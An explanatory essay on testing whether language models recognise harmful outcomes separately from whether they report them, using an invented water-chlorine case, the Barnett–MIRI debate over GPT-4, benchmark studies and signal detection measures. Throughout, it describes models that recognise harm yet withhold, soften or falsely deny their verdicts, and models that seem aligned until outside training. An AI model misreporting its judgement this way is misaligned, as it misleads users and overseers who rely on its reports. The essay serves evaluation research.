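# Separating a model's ability to judge outcomes from its willingness to report the judgement

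## What it means to recognise an outcome and to report it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce text in response to requests. People now ask these models to judge whether a treatment plan is safe, whether a contract cheats one of its parties, or whether a proposed action will end well. Evaluators, the people who test models, therefore want to know whether a model can tell a good outcome from a bad one. They usually ask the model and grade its answers, but this works less well than one would expect.

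In an invented case, a town's water utility plans to save money by switching off the chlorine at its treatment plant for a week. An appendix to the plan mentions that the reservoir takes run-off from a cattle farm. Anyone who puts the two facts together can see that people will drink contaminated water and some will fall ill. A model reads the whole plan, appendix included, and answers that it sees no problem.

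Perhaps the model never connected the run-off with the chlorine, or perhaps it did, but its training or instructions steered it away from criticising a client's plan. The transcript looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. A model that missed the danger needs more ability, but if it recognised the danger and kept quiet, more ability might only make its false reassurance more fluent.

Recognition is the model's ability to tell good outcomes from bad ones, whether or not its answers reflect that ability. The report is the judgement the model states in its answer. Willingness is the model's disposition to state a judgement it has reached, and it varies with topic, setting and stakes. For example, the same model might condemn the chlorine plan when answering a student but approve it when writing for the utility's press office. The MASK benchmark, which tests honesty under pressure,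 similarly distinguishes a model's belief from its statement. None of these terms implies that the model is conscious. Recognition only requires that the model's answers, internal activity or choices differ between good and bad outcomes.

Recognising that the chlorine plan is bad also takes two steps, and a model can fail at either. It has to make the factual judgement that the bacteria will survive, and the evaluative judgement that illness is a harm the saving doesn't excuse.

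### The four combinations

A model may or may not be able to tell bad outcomes from good ones, and it may or may not call the bad plan bad, which gives four cases. Adding a harmless version of the plan helps show which of these cases an evaluator can tell apart by questioning the model. In this version, the same utility switches off the same chlorine for the same week, but the plant is shut and the town drinks treated water from a neighbouring town.

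| Can the model tell bad from good? | Does it call the bad plan bad? | Answer on the dangerous plan | Answer on the harmless twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Bad" | "Fine" |
| Yes | No, it withholds the judgement | "Fine" | "Fine" |
| No | No | "Fine" | "Fine" |
| No | Yes, from trained caution | "Bad" | "Bad" |

The model in the bottom row is easy to forget. Its training rewarded warnings, so it warns whenever it meets chlorine, or a reservoir, or a plan to save money. On the dangerous plan it gives the correct answer, and a test made up only of dangerous plans would give it full marks. This is moral performance without moral competence: the right verdict, reached for no reason that has to do with the harm. The harmless twin exposes it. (One pair proves little, of course. A coin toss gets both answers right a quarter of the time.)

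Twins don't help distinguish the two middle rows. A model that recognises the danger but withholds its judgement gives the same pair of answers as a model that doesn't recognise it, and their answers will still match if the evaluator asks the same question about more plans. To tell the two models apart, the evaluator has to change how they ask or examine something other than the answer.

The share of dangerous plans that a model calls bad does not show how many it recognised as bad. Suppose three models each read a hundred dangerous plans and call sixty of them bad. The first recognises sixty and reports them all. The second recognises all hundred but withholds its judgement on forty, perhaps the forty that involve a paying client. The third recognises none and issues warnings at random. All three score 60%, but they should not be trusted with the same job.

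### Where the gap comes from

Developers build these models in two stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Human writing contains many judgements about how things turned out, so a base model already has much of the knowledge it needs to recognise outcomes. But it does not reliably answer questions, and given the chlorine plan, it may continue with a second plan or a letter of complaint to a local newspaper.

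Post-training turns the base model into an assistant and teaches it what to decline. In a common version, people rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If the raters give low scores to verdicts on some topic, the model learns to avoid giving them. An avoided conclusion is a judgement that training has taught the model to hedge, soften, deny or refuse to give.

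Text can also change what a model reports, without any change to its weights. One example is a system prompt, an instruction that the business deploying the model places before the user's question, such as one saying that the model works for the utility's communications team. A judgement can also appear in the chain of thought, the working that many models write out before the final answer, but be missing from the answer itself. For example, a model might note the cattle farm in its working, then praise the savings in its answer without mentioning the farm.

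A model can avoid reporting its judgement in four ways. It can refuse to judge, for example by saying that it can't comment on operational decisions. It can hedge, listing many considerations without giving a verdict. It can soften the verdict, identifying the problem but understating it, as when it describes a probable illness as a minor concern to keep an eye on. Or it can deny its judgement with a false statement, such as "I see no problem".

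A refusal is visible, so an evaluator who marks it as a failure to recognise the outcome can easily correct the score. A softened verdict is harder to catch, because any yes-or-no marking scheme will count "minor concern" as a success. A false statement is the hardest to detect, because it looks identical to ignorance. Most of these responses can also have an innocent explanation. A model may hedge because the plan leaves out how much run-off reaches the reservoir, and the hedge then accurately reports real uncertainty. The wording of one answer therefore can't establish avoidance, and the evaluator needs separate evidence that the model had reached a firmer judgement than the one it stated.

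### The dispute over GPT-4

Matthew Barnett's 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* started a long argument, much of which depended on this distinction, though not everyone involved noticed. Barnett disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long held that advanced AI will be very hard to make safe. All three replied. The evidence at issue was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Far more capable models have since replaced it, so the exchange is now worth reading for its reasoning rather than as evidence about current systems.

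Barnett started from what MIRI had called the value identification problem, the problem of singling out valuable outcomes for a machine. In his reading, solving it means having an explicit function that takes any outcome and returns its value about as accurately as an ordinary person would. A system that merely understands human values doesn't supply this, because it "might lie to you, or simply stay silent". He argued that GPT-4 went further because it could "transparently pinpoint to us which outcomes are good" and which are bad, on request and in plain text. He concluded that developers could ask a successor of GPT-4 to judge outcomes and treat its answers as an adequate value function. He said none of this showed that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

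Barnett was claiming both that the model could recognise outcomes and that it was willing to report its judgement of them, and the willingness makes the claim interesting. A model without that willingness might lie or refuse to answer. Barnett's evidence was that people asked GPT-4 ethical questions in everyday use and generally got reasonable answers. This is decent evidence about the questions people ordinarily ask, but weak evidence about all outcomes, because everyday questions include few where the model had been trained or told to give an answer that differed from its judgement.

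Soares replied that he had expected good answers to moral questions all along. He recalled a conversation from late 2021 or early 2022 in which people from OpenAI, or possibly Anthropic, suggested testing whether language models have trouble with ethical questions. He predicted that such questions would be no harder for them than any others. His reply relies on the principle that an observation should move someone from one view to another only to the extent that the second view made it more likely than the first did. If an optimist and a pessimist both expect a language model to recommend calling the emergency services when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, that recommendation gives no reason to favour either view.

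John Wentworth, another participant in the thread, went further and called such answers "approximately-zero evidence" on the problems MIRI cares about. A system trained hard to predict human text will predict human answers to moral questions, whatever is going on inside it.

Barnett and MIRI hardly differ on whether AI can recognise good outcomes, and Barnett protested repeatedly that he had never accused MIRI of thinking AI would fail to understand human values. MIRI's replies are strong against anyone who infers from good answers that a system will act well, but weaker against Barnett's claim about having a judge that people can consult. Lauro Langosco, who thought Barnett was mistaken, split that claim into GPT-4's understanding of human values and its willingness to answer honestly. He admitted that he had missed the part about willingness on his first reading, and he couldn't see why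 willingness mattered so much to Barnett.

The distinction might matter because of how Barnett wanted to use the judge. Bensinger asked what anyone gains by querying a machine when they could query a person. One answer in the thread was that a model can deliver judgements far faster and for far longer than any human, producing enough of them to train another AI system. Barnett thought it more likely than not that a general strategy of this kind would work to his satisfaction, provided that other problems were solved along the way. Misreporting would then do more harm, because a model that softens its verdicts would pass the softening on to every system trained on its answers, while a human adviser who does the same misleads only a few clients. Daniel Kokotajlo raised a related case, in which a plainly harmful text happens to make the judging model give it a high mark. A system that had learned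 to pursue high marks would produce that text once it found out about it.

The key premise is that language models "don't systematically deceive us about their judgement", as Langosco put it when paraphrasing Barnett. Ordinary questions can't test this, because a model that reports its own assessment and a model that reports whatever its raters would approve will give different answers only where the raters are mistaken or would rather not know. Soares attributed to Yudkowsky an old thought experiment in which an AI wonders whether its objective is what humans value or what humans give a thumbs-up to. The AI could settle the matter by constructing an example that looks good to humans but isn't. A commenter sympathetic to MIRI stated the general worry that a system may seem aligned and not show its fault until it is operating outside the context of its training.

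A commenter called dsj found it "highly implausible" that GPT-4 was engaged in this kind of deception, largely because it wasn't capable enough to keep up a pretence until an opportunity arose. That seems right about elaborate deception by a 2023 model, but it doesn't rule out such deception by more capable successors. It also doesn't address simpler misreporting, since a model can soften a verdict that its raters used to mark down without any plan to deceive.

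Soares's description of these systems allows for a gap between recognising an outcome and reporting it. He wrote that pretraining lets a model predict how people would answer small moral dilemmas, and that further training makes the answers sound unobjectionable. This further training affects what the model reports, but it is less clear whether it also affects what the model recognises. Another commenter compared it to a mask painted over a simulation with no morals of its own, then pointed to evidence against that picture: the training had made the model duller, which suggests that it altered more than how the answers sound. If that is right, an evaluator can't assume that a silent model still has the judgement intact, because training may have damaged it.

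Barnett and Soares also disagreed about what counts as judging an outcome's value correctly. Barnett's standard was an ordinary person's judgement. Soares wanted something that would hold up even if a very powerful system pursued it to the limit, and he denied that anyone's answers to dilemmas contain it. The ordinary standard is enough for an evaluator with a chlorine plan, but a model that meets it may not meet Soares's.

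### What "the model's actual assessment" can mean

People who argue about such cases soon say that the model "really" judged the plan to be bad. That claim could mean several things.

A model's assessment of an outcome could be defined as the judgement that stays the same across neutral questions. The evaluator asks about the outcome in many ways, such as a yes-or-no question, a rating out of ten, a story, or a version without the water company's name, none of which gives the model a reason to misreport. If the answers agree, they are taken as the model's assessment. Anyone can check this, which is a great advantage, but broad training can also produce stable answers. A model that has learned never to fault a water company will answer "no problem" to every version, and its answers will look sincere. Inconsistent answers are also hard to interpret, since they may come from intermittent reluctance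 to report a judgement or from the lack of a settled one.

Recognising an outcome could also mean holding information about it inside the model. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activity, might separate dangerous plans from their harmless counterparts even though the model's answers do not. But a model built from human text carries information about what all sorts of people would say, so it can represent both the toxicologist's verdict on the chlorine plan and the press officer's. Finding the toxicologist's verdict shows that the distinction exists somewhere in the model, but the model may not use it. Wentworth gave the extreme example of an imaginary machine that runs full physical simulations of the universe from a vast number of starting points. He argued that it could match GPT's answers about morality while containing nothing of the sort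 that could point the machine at human values.

In the last sense, a model's assessment is whatever steers its choices when it is put in charge of the valves. This sense concerns what an AI prefers, which Yudkowsky insisted is distinct from what it can predict about human preferences. One critic in the thread asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences, and argued that success in steering a model's behaviour, such as getting it to flatter users less, might be real evidence about its motives. That is a fair challenge to confident claims about what goes on inside these systems. A more practical problem for the evaluator is that conduct reflects obedience as well as assessment. A model may recognise the danger and still open the valves because the operator told it to.

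A model's stable answers, internal activity and conduct can disagree. Suppose a model answers "no problem" to every neutral question about the chlorine plan, but a probe of its internal activity separates dangerous plans from harmless ones nineteen times in twenty. When given the utility's calendar to manage, the model books a boil-water notice for the week in question. It consistently says the plan is safe, while its internal activity and conduct both suggest that it judges the plan dangerous. Another model could easily do the reverse, condemning the plan whenever anyone asks but carrying it out without comment when given the job. The second model would be the better adviser, but the first would be the better choice to run the waterworks.

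## Choosing outcomes whose value is known

An evaluator has to know that the chlorine plan is dangerous before concluding that a model missed the danger or hid it. Someone therefore has to sort the outcomes into good and bad before the test begins, without relying on the model being tested. If its own answers were the standard, it could never be marked wrong. Using a second model's answers is only a little better. If the raters who trained both models marked down criticism of utilities, both models will rate the plan as fine, and the answer key will omit the danger too.

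### Where an answer key can come from

The safest answer key is a rule that computes the answer, as in the FLIPACT benchmark. Suppose the test states a regulation that water leaving a treatment plant must contain at least a set amount of chlorine per litre. Arithmetic settles whether a dosing schedule breaks the regulation, and the evaluator can generate thousands of schedules that no model saw in training. This method is narrow, because the rule settles only whether a schedule is a breach, and the evaluator has to stipulate that breaches are bad.

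Rules can settle a limited range of moral questions. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models in simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site, detects a chemical leak, and has instructions to wait for legal review before it intervenes. This is a dilemma, but the paper also tested a version with an added detail, such as a manager's permission to intervene, that made one option better for every party and acceptable to everyone in charge. An evaluator needs very little moral theory to mark the model's choice in that version.

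Where no rule applies, evaluators usually use agreed labels. They ask many people about a case and keep it if nearly everyone gives the same answer. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) found that existing evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgements of this kind. But labels only record what people say, and people can be wrong. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with arithmetic, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger. This is a serious problem where the labellers are mistaken or squeamish, but hardly matters for plain harms such as contaminated water, which people judge correctly. Contested political questions have no agreed label, so forcing a model to choose reveals its leaning but doesn't measure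 its accuracy.

Experts can judge cases that are too intricate to settle by vote, but their answer keys also have flaws. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) contrasts its benchmark of moral dilemmas with tests in domains that have objectively correct answers. Philosophers wrote a rubric for each dilemma, listing the points a good analysis should cover. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, checked the rubrics and found that 44% broke the benchmark's own requirement that they be general. Rewriting the rubrics to meet this requirement raised scores by 18.4 points on average, so that much of the models' apparent weakness had come from the marking.

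When there is no agreed answer, an evaluator can still check whether a model's judgements are consistent. Rewording a case shouldn't change the verdict, and steadily raising the stakes shouldn't make it swing back and forth. Libert and colleagues scored models on both. In one of their tests, a simulated job at a financial firm, a customer asks about the firm's data policy, and the model has instructions to send a link instead of answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the customer the details nearly every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed the instruction in 85–90% of runs. Yet their coherence scores were almost identical, at 0.81 and 0.80. A model that contradicts itself has no settled judgement to measure, but a consistent model may still be wrong, so consistency checks can only supplement an answer key.

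### Predicting an outcome and judging it

Most tests give a single mark for both predicting the illness and judging that the saving doesn't excuse it. An evaluator can test these separately by writing three versions of the item. The first gives the plan and asks only what will happen. The second states the result (forty people were ill for a week, and the utility saved a few thousand pounds) and asks whether that was a good outcome. The third gives the plan and asks for a verdict. If a model predicts the illness and condemns it when told of it, yet approves the plan, it either failed to combine the prediction with the value judgement or combined them and didn't report the conclusion. If a model condemns the illness but doesn't predict it, it probably lacks the relevant knowledge of microbiology. However, a model that has learned not to embarrass utilities may deny that anyone would fall ill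 even when it could predict the illness.

The answer key also has to match the question. If a dry week happens to keep the run-off out of the reservoir, the outcome is fine even though the plan was reckless. A model that answers "bad" has judged the risk correctly but the outcome incorrectly, and a key based only on the outcome will mark it wrong even if the question was about the risk.

### Sets of four

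Once the evaluator has a key, they can build the test from sets of four items. Each set has a good and a bad outcome for each of two topics, one that the model discusses freely and one that training discourages it from criticizing. For example, a developer might have trained a model never to criticize water utilities, but not restricted what it says about dairies.

| | Permitted topic | Avoided topic |
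|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome | A dairy switches off its pasteuriser for a week, and an appendix mentions infected cows | A utility switches off its chlorine for a week, and an appendix mentions run-off from a cattle farm |
| Good outcome | The same dairy does the same, but sells milk that another firm has already pasteurised | The same utility does the same, but the town drinks a neighbouring town's treated water |

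For both bad items, the model must connect a fact in an appendix with a fact in the plan, infer that people will swallow bacteria, and judge that this harm outweighs the saving. Suppose the model calls 90% of the bad dairy plans bad but only 50% of the bad water plans, and rarely objects to a harmless plan on either topic. The dairy results show that it can reason this way, and the harmless plans show that it isn't objecting to everything. A failure confined to the avoided topic therefore points to avoidance. If the model had also failed on the dairy plans, the results would suggest weak ability or a general habit of approving plans, and the evaluator would have no evidence of avoidance.

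The same pattern can arise without any avoidance if the water plans are harder, perhaps because their appendices are longer or because the danger takes one more step to infer. To check, the evaluator can give the same items to a model of similar ability that criticises utilities freely. If that model scores 92% on the bad dairy plans and 84% on the bad water plans, difficulty accounts for roughly 8 points of the first model's 40-point gap, which leaves 32 to explain. A base model hasn't yet learned to avoid anything, but it answers questions so erratically that its scores are hard to use for this comparison.

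Missing knowledge is harder to rule out. A developer who wants a model to avoid a topic can remove texts about it before pretraining, and the model will then look reluctant when it is ignorant. An evaluator can test for this with plain factual questions, such as whether *Campylobacter*, a bacterium common in cattle, survives in untreated water. A model that answers correctly has the knowledge it needed. A wrong answer is less informative, because a model that denies a danger in its verdict may also deny the underlying fact. Topics that a government censors are therefore useful test cases, since the facts are on record elsewhere and the evaluator can look for traces of them in the model.

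### How many items

If a model calls a fraction *p* of *n* independent items bad, the standard error of that fraction is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 200 items in a cell and a rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs about 7 points either way. The difference between two such cells has a standard error of 5 points, so differences under about 10 points could easily be noise. Halving the error takes four times as many items. In the example above, with 200 items per cell, the leftover 32 points have a standard error of about 5, which gives an interval from roughly 22 to 42, wide but well above zero.

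These figures assume 200 different items. If the items are twenty stories, each worded ten ways, and a model gives the same answer to every wording of a story, the evaluator has only twenty pieces of information and a standard error of 11 points. Running one item repeatedly is worse still, because it produces a precise rate that may not hold for another wording. When Libert and colleagues left a dilemma unresolved, they ran each wording 100 times at each level of stakes, which made the error for any single wording small. They then compared five wordings of the same case, keeping every morally relevant fact constant. For eight of the nine models, the rate of choosing an action differed by more than 50 points between wordings somewhere in the test, and the largest difference was 99 points.

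In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that answers shifted when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". If the avoided items happen to use one label format and the permitted items another, the format alone could produce the gap. The evaluator should use the same format for all four items in a set, then repeat the test with other formats.

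### When the right answer isn't enough

Nearly everyone agrees that making a town ill is bad. On harder moral questions, a correct answer proves less, because a model may have learned it without learning the reason for it. Julia Haas and colleagues focus on this problem in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. They define moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations, as the university news site UAB Reporter (2026) explains with the help of co-author Joshua May.

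Haas and colleagues' main worry is what they call the facsimile problem. As Libert and colleagues summarize it, a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. The worry is reasonable, since the standard moral test questions are widely available online, along with commentary on the answers, and models train on both. Haas and colleagues propose writing cases that no model has trained on, then varying both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, protecting a surprise party makes it acceptable to lie to a spouse, but the day of the week makes no difference. The harmless twin of the chlorine plan is a test of this kind.

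Competence requires more than recognition, because a model could separate bad plans from good ones by some cue that happens to accompany danger. That would count as recognition on that set of items but not as competence. Competence doesn't require a good report, since a competent model might not reveal its judgement. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't settle whether it is competent. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning can justify a verdict that came from a planted bias without mentioning the bias. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on tests of moral reasoning, the evaluations that do mark justifications usually check them for consistency or invented facts, or ask for raters' impressions, and don't test whether the reasoning supports the decision.

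Kilov and colleagues tested an earlier step, whether a model notices what matters when nobody has pointed it out. They began with twelve cases from published test sets, whose writers make the relevant features easy to notice by leaving out irrelevant detail, choosing verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and ending on an explicit dilemma. Six models identified the morally relevant features of each case, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a judgement and listed further information they would want. Twenty-two members of the public did the same for a few cases each, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each case. When 590 raters compared the answers in pairs, four of the six models beat the human answers at identifying relevant features, and no model did significantly worse than the humans on any part of the task.

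The researchers then took twelve unpublished stories, removed the moral language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. When 586 new raters judged the answers, three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest shortfall. Judging by its scores, raters preferred its answer to the human one about 53% of the time on the published cases and about 41% on the new ones. No model differed significantly from the public at giving reasons or drawing conclusions. Professional philosophers, whom the researchers had added as a higher standard, did no better than the public on any question. That is a problem for anyone who plans to use experts' answers as the answer key, although the raters were themselves laypeople.

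No model in this study had an obvious reason to withhold its judgement, so the shortfall looks like a failure of recognition. But the shortfall is modest, and the comparison isn't clean because the second experiment changed the stories, the raters and the human answers all at once. On average 73% of raters sided with the majority on a given comparison, but eight raters answering at random would average about 64%. GPT-4o, one of the models that didn't fall behind, had also rewritten the stories. All six models are now old. Even so, if the crucial fact is harder to find in the water plans than in the dairy plans, a model that isn't avoiding anything can still fail on the water plans alone.

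Zhu and Lazar reach a much more favorable conclusion about moral reasoning. (Lazar also co-wrote the Kilov study.) They suspected that MoReBench underrated models by asking for an open-ended analysis, in which no sensible writer would include every consideration. So they asked the models to write the rubric, as the philosophers had. An automated judge then checked how much of each human rubric appeared in the model's version. On 100 dilemmas, three frontier models captured 83.6–89.0% of the human rubrics' content, while their open-ended answers had scored 68.2–71.9% against the same rubrics. Four small models improved far more, from 53.5–58.4% to 81.2–86.2%.

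This is good evidence that an essay understates what a model can recognise. The models supplied most of the missing considerations when asked for them, with no change to their weights and no sign that they had been hiding anything. This matters when evaluating a topic that models avoid, since an answer may omit a consideration only because of the kind of answer requested. The evidence for good moral judgement is weaker, because the capture score rewards a list for each human point it includes and doesn't penalise it for irrelevant ones. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 85.7% and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the measure has trouble separating strong models from weak ones. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish the knowledge shown in a rubric from the ability to organise it into a sound answer.

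*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) used no key and tested whether models' choices fit any ranking of wrongs. A ranking has to be transitive: if betraying an ally is worse than disobeying a leader, and disobeying a leader is worse than hurting someone's feelings, then betraying an ally must be worse than hurting someone's feelings. The researchers formed all 21 pairs from seven kinds of wrong and asked five models which wrong in each pair was worse. They did this at six levels of severity and with the options in both orders, which produced 60 sets of choices. They didn't need repeated runs because they directly read the probability that a model gave to each option.

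Each of the 60 sets was tested against three standards. The weakest requires a single ranking of the wrongs such that, for every pair, the model picks the one ranked worse with a probability of at least one half. Of the 60 sets, 36 met this standard, but only 8 met a stricter version with a threshold of nine tenths. The remaining standard allows the model's answers to come from a mixture of several rankings, and 13 sets met it. If P(x,y) is the probability that the model calls x worse than y, any such mixture must satisfy P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1. A model that always calls x worse than y and y worse than z, but calls x worse than z only half the time, gets 1.5 and fails, even though it meets the weakest standard.

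A model choosing at random would pass the weakest test in about one of every 400 sets, so a result of 36 out of 60 shows that the choices follow some pattern, though it may not be a moral one. Swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, physical harm went from Grok's worst wrong to its second least bad. A habit of favouring whichever option comes first could produce reversals like that. Pooling each model's twelve sets hid this problem. Four of the five models then showed a clear ranking with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, much as most people would rank them. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the sets that went into it.

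Wasson and colleagues had to switch off the models' reasoning to read the probabilities, so their result covers only answers given without reasoning. They also point out that this kind of moral weighing requires transitive choices, but that transitive choices don't prove a model is doing it. A model that fails the test may still be able to recognise a bad outcome. Telling a wounded bystander from an unharmed one doesn't require a view on whether wrecking a temple is worse than betraying an ally, and many capable people have no such view.

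## Measuring recognition and reluctance as two quantities

A test with harmless twins gives the evaluator two rates. The hit rate, H, is the fraction of bad outcomes that the model calls bad, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the fraction of good outcomes that it calls bad. Signal detection theory turns these rates into one number for how well the answers separate bad outcomes from good ones and another for how reluctant the model is to answer "bad".

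### A threshold on the evidence

The theory supposes that each outcome gives the model some evidence that the outcome is bad. The chlorine plan with the cattle farm gives much more than its harmless counterpart, but the amount varies, and a few harmless plans will look worse than some dangerous ones. Suppose the amounts for good outcomes form a bell curve, and the amounts for bad outcomes form another of the same width, centred on a higher value. The model answers "bad" whenever the evidence passes a fixed threshold.

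Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. At c = 0 the model has no bias toward either answer. When c is positive, the model answers "bad" only on stronger evidence than at c = 0.

Nobody can observe the curves directly, but an evaluator can work back to them from H and F. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.98) is about 2.05 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. If the halfway point is zero, the bad outcomes centre on d′/2 and the good ones on −d′/2. A threshold at c then gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other, and then adding them, gives:

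d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A model that guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ is zero however often it answers "bad".

The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual correction adds a half to the count and one to the number of outcomes, so 0 false alarms in 100 outcomes gives a rate of 0.5/101. With this correction, a model that makes no mistakes gets a d′ of 5.16 on a test with 100 outcomes of each kind, but 3.96 on a test with 20 of each. Very high d′ values therefore partly reflect the size of the test.

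### Two models that are both 74% accurate

Suppose two models each judge 100 bad outcomes and 100 good ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes it calls bad | 50 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| Good outcomes it calls bad | 2 of 100 | 26 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 74% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.05 | 1.29 |
| Criterion, c | 1.03 | 0 |
| Predicted accuracy with a neutral criterion | 85% | 74% |
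| Predicted score in a forced choice | 93% | 82% |

Both models are right 148 times out of 200, but A is better than B at telling good outcomes from bad ones. A misses half of the dangerous plans because it answers "bad" only on very strong evidence, whereas B doesn't favour either answer. More ability would help B, while A might only need an instruction to answer "bad" on weaker evidence.

The last two rows are calculated from d′. With the threshold at the halfway point, a model gets a share Φ(d′/2) right, where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position back into a proportion. For A this is Φ(1.03), or 85%. In a forced choice, the model is shown one good and one bad outcome and has to pick the bad one, so a general reluctance to answer "bad" doesn't affect the score. The model is right whenever the bad outcome gives stronger evidence of being bad than the good one does. The difference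 between the two amounts of evidence has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so the expected score is Φ(d′/√2), which is 93% for A.

A positive criterion isn't a sign of dishonesty. If only one plan in ten is dangerous and a missed danger is no worse than a false alarm, the most accurate criterion for A is ln(9)/2.05, or 1.07, where 9 is the number of harmless plans for each dangerous one. This is almost exactly A's current criterion. For drinking water, a missed danger is far worse than a false alarm, so the criterion should be lower.

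Two hundred answers per model also give stronger evidence of a difference in criterion than of a difference in sensitivity. The two criteria differ by more than five standard errors, but the two d′ values differ by only about two. Most of that uncertainty comes from A having only two false alarms. With one, its d′ would have been 2.33, and with four, 1.75.

An evaluator can also plot H against F for every threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A's curve passes through a hit rate of 50% at 2% false alarms, 85% at 15%, and 98% at 50%. Making A more willing to answer "bad" moves it along this curve, whereas better separation would move it to a higher one. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the expected score in a forced choice, so it is 0.93 for A and 0.82 for B.

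### Why suppression can look like blindness

These calculations assume that reluctance acts like a higher threshold for calling a plan bad, but training that suppresses one particular conclusion may work differently. Suppose a model calls 98% of dangerous dairy plans bad but only 2% of dangerous water plans, and calls 2% of safe plans bad on both topics. Its d′ is 4.11 on dairy plans and 0 on water plans. A d′ of 0 suggests that the model cannot tell dangerous water plans from safe ones, but it may have recognised every dangerous plan and still called nearly all of them fine.

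If the model still had a d′ of 4.11 on water and had only raised its threshold for answering "bad", a hit rate of 2% would come with fewer than one false alarm in a billion. The observed 2% of false alarms would then have to be slips unrelated to the evidence, such as misread appendices. Even without slips, the test would greatly underestimate d′, because 2 hits in 100 and no false alarms in 100 give a corrected value of only about 0.6. A test of ordinary size cannot measure sensitivity when the model answers "bad" so rarely.

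Milder suppression has the same effect to a lesser degree. In the earlier dairy and water utility example, the model called 90% of the bad dairy plans bad and 50% of the bad water plans. With a false-alarm rate of 2% on each topic, d′ is 3.34 for dairies and 2.05 for water. From these figures alone, an evaluator would conclude that the model is less able to judge water plans.

Pooling the topics hides the problem. If half of each model's 200 outcomes concern dairies and half concern water, the heavily suppressed model labels 50 bad outcomes as bad, 49 about dairies and 1 about water, and mislabels 2 good outcomes as bad. Model A has the same totals, so it might be reluctant to report bad outcomes on every subject or only on one.

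A forced choice can help to distinguish these cases. A uniformly cautious model should score about 93%. A model that still suppresses its verdict on water would score nearly 100% on dairies and 50% on water, or about 75% overall. One that stops suppressing it when forced to choose would score nearly 100% on both. Evaluators should in any case calculate d′ and c separately for each topic. A high d′ is good evidence that the model recognises bad outcomes, or at least some cue that goes with them. A low d′ could mean that the model failed to recognise them or that it failed to report them. A raised threshold cannot produce a d′ below zero, which *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) links to post-training.

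If an evaluator can see the probability a model gives to each possible answer, those probabilities may distinguish outcomes for which the model gives the same answer. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 288 pairs of maths problems and asked whether it had enough information to solve each one. One problem in each pair was complete, and the other lacked a necessary fact. The model answered "No" to both problems in 187 pairs. Yet its probabilities favoured "Yes" more strongly for the complete problem in 92% of all 288 pairs, so they must have done so in well over 80% of those 187. However, nobody had trained this model to avoid answering "Yes", and training that suppresses a conclusion might also shrink these differences in probability.

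### Reluctance, or a preference for "No"

The criterion combines every leaning in a model's answers, including a preference for one word. A model that answers "No" to "Is this outcome bad?" may be reluctant to condemn the outcome, or it may answer "No" to most questions. Dong and colleagues separated these two explanations with FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions about everyday tools. Each question describes a physical state, names a tool and asks whether using it is a wise choice. In FLIPACT, "Yes" approves an action, so a conservative model is reluctant to approve, whereas the model that misses dangerous water plans is reluctant to condemn.

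FLIPACT computes its answers with a rule that represents the state as a whole number v, where 0 is normal, and the tool as a change m of up to three steps in either direction. The evidence for using the tool is ΔU = |v| − |v + m|, which is how much closer to normal the tool brings the state, and the correct answer is "Yes" when ΔU is positive. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 in a very dry room, while an industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps scores −3 there and +3 in a dangerously wet room. Many questions come in sets of four like this, which pair two tools with two states so that each tool is right in one state and wrong in the other. Language models estimated what each tool does but didn't write the answers.

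The researchers tested 44 open models with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted a curve to the share of "Yes" answers at each level of evidence. The steepness of the curve measures sensitivity, and the point where the curve crosses 50%, τ, measures the criterion. Within a family of models, sensitivity generally rose with size. The criterion was less predictable. Two versions of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had values of +2.18 and −1.10. With reasoning switched off, the researchers could estimate the criterion well for 21 models, 18 of which were conservative.

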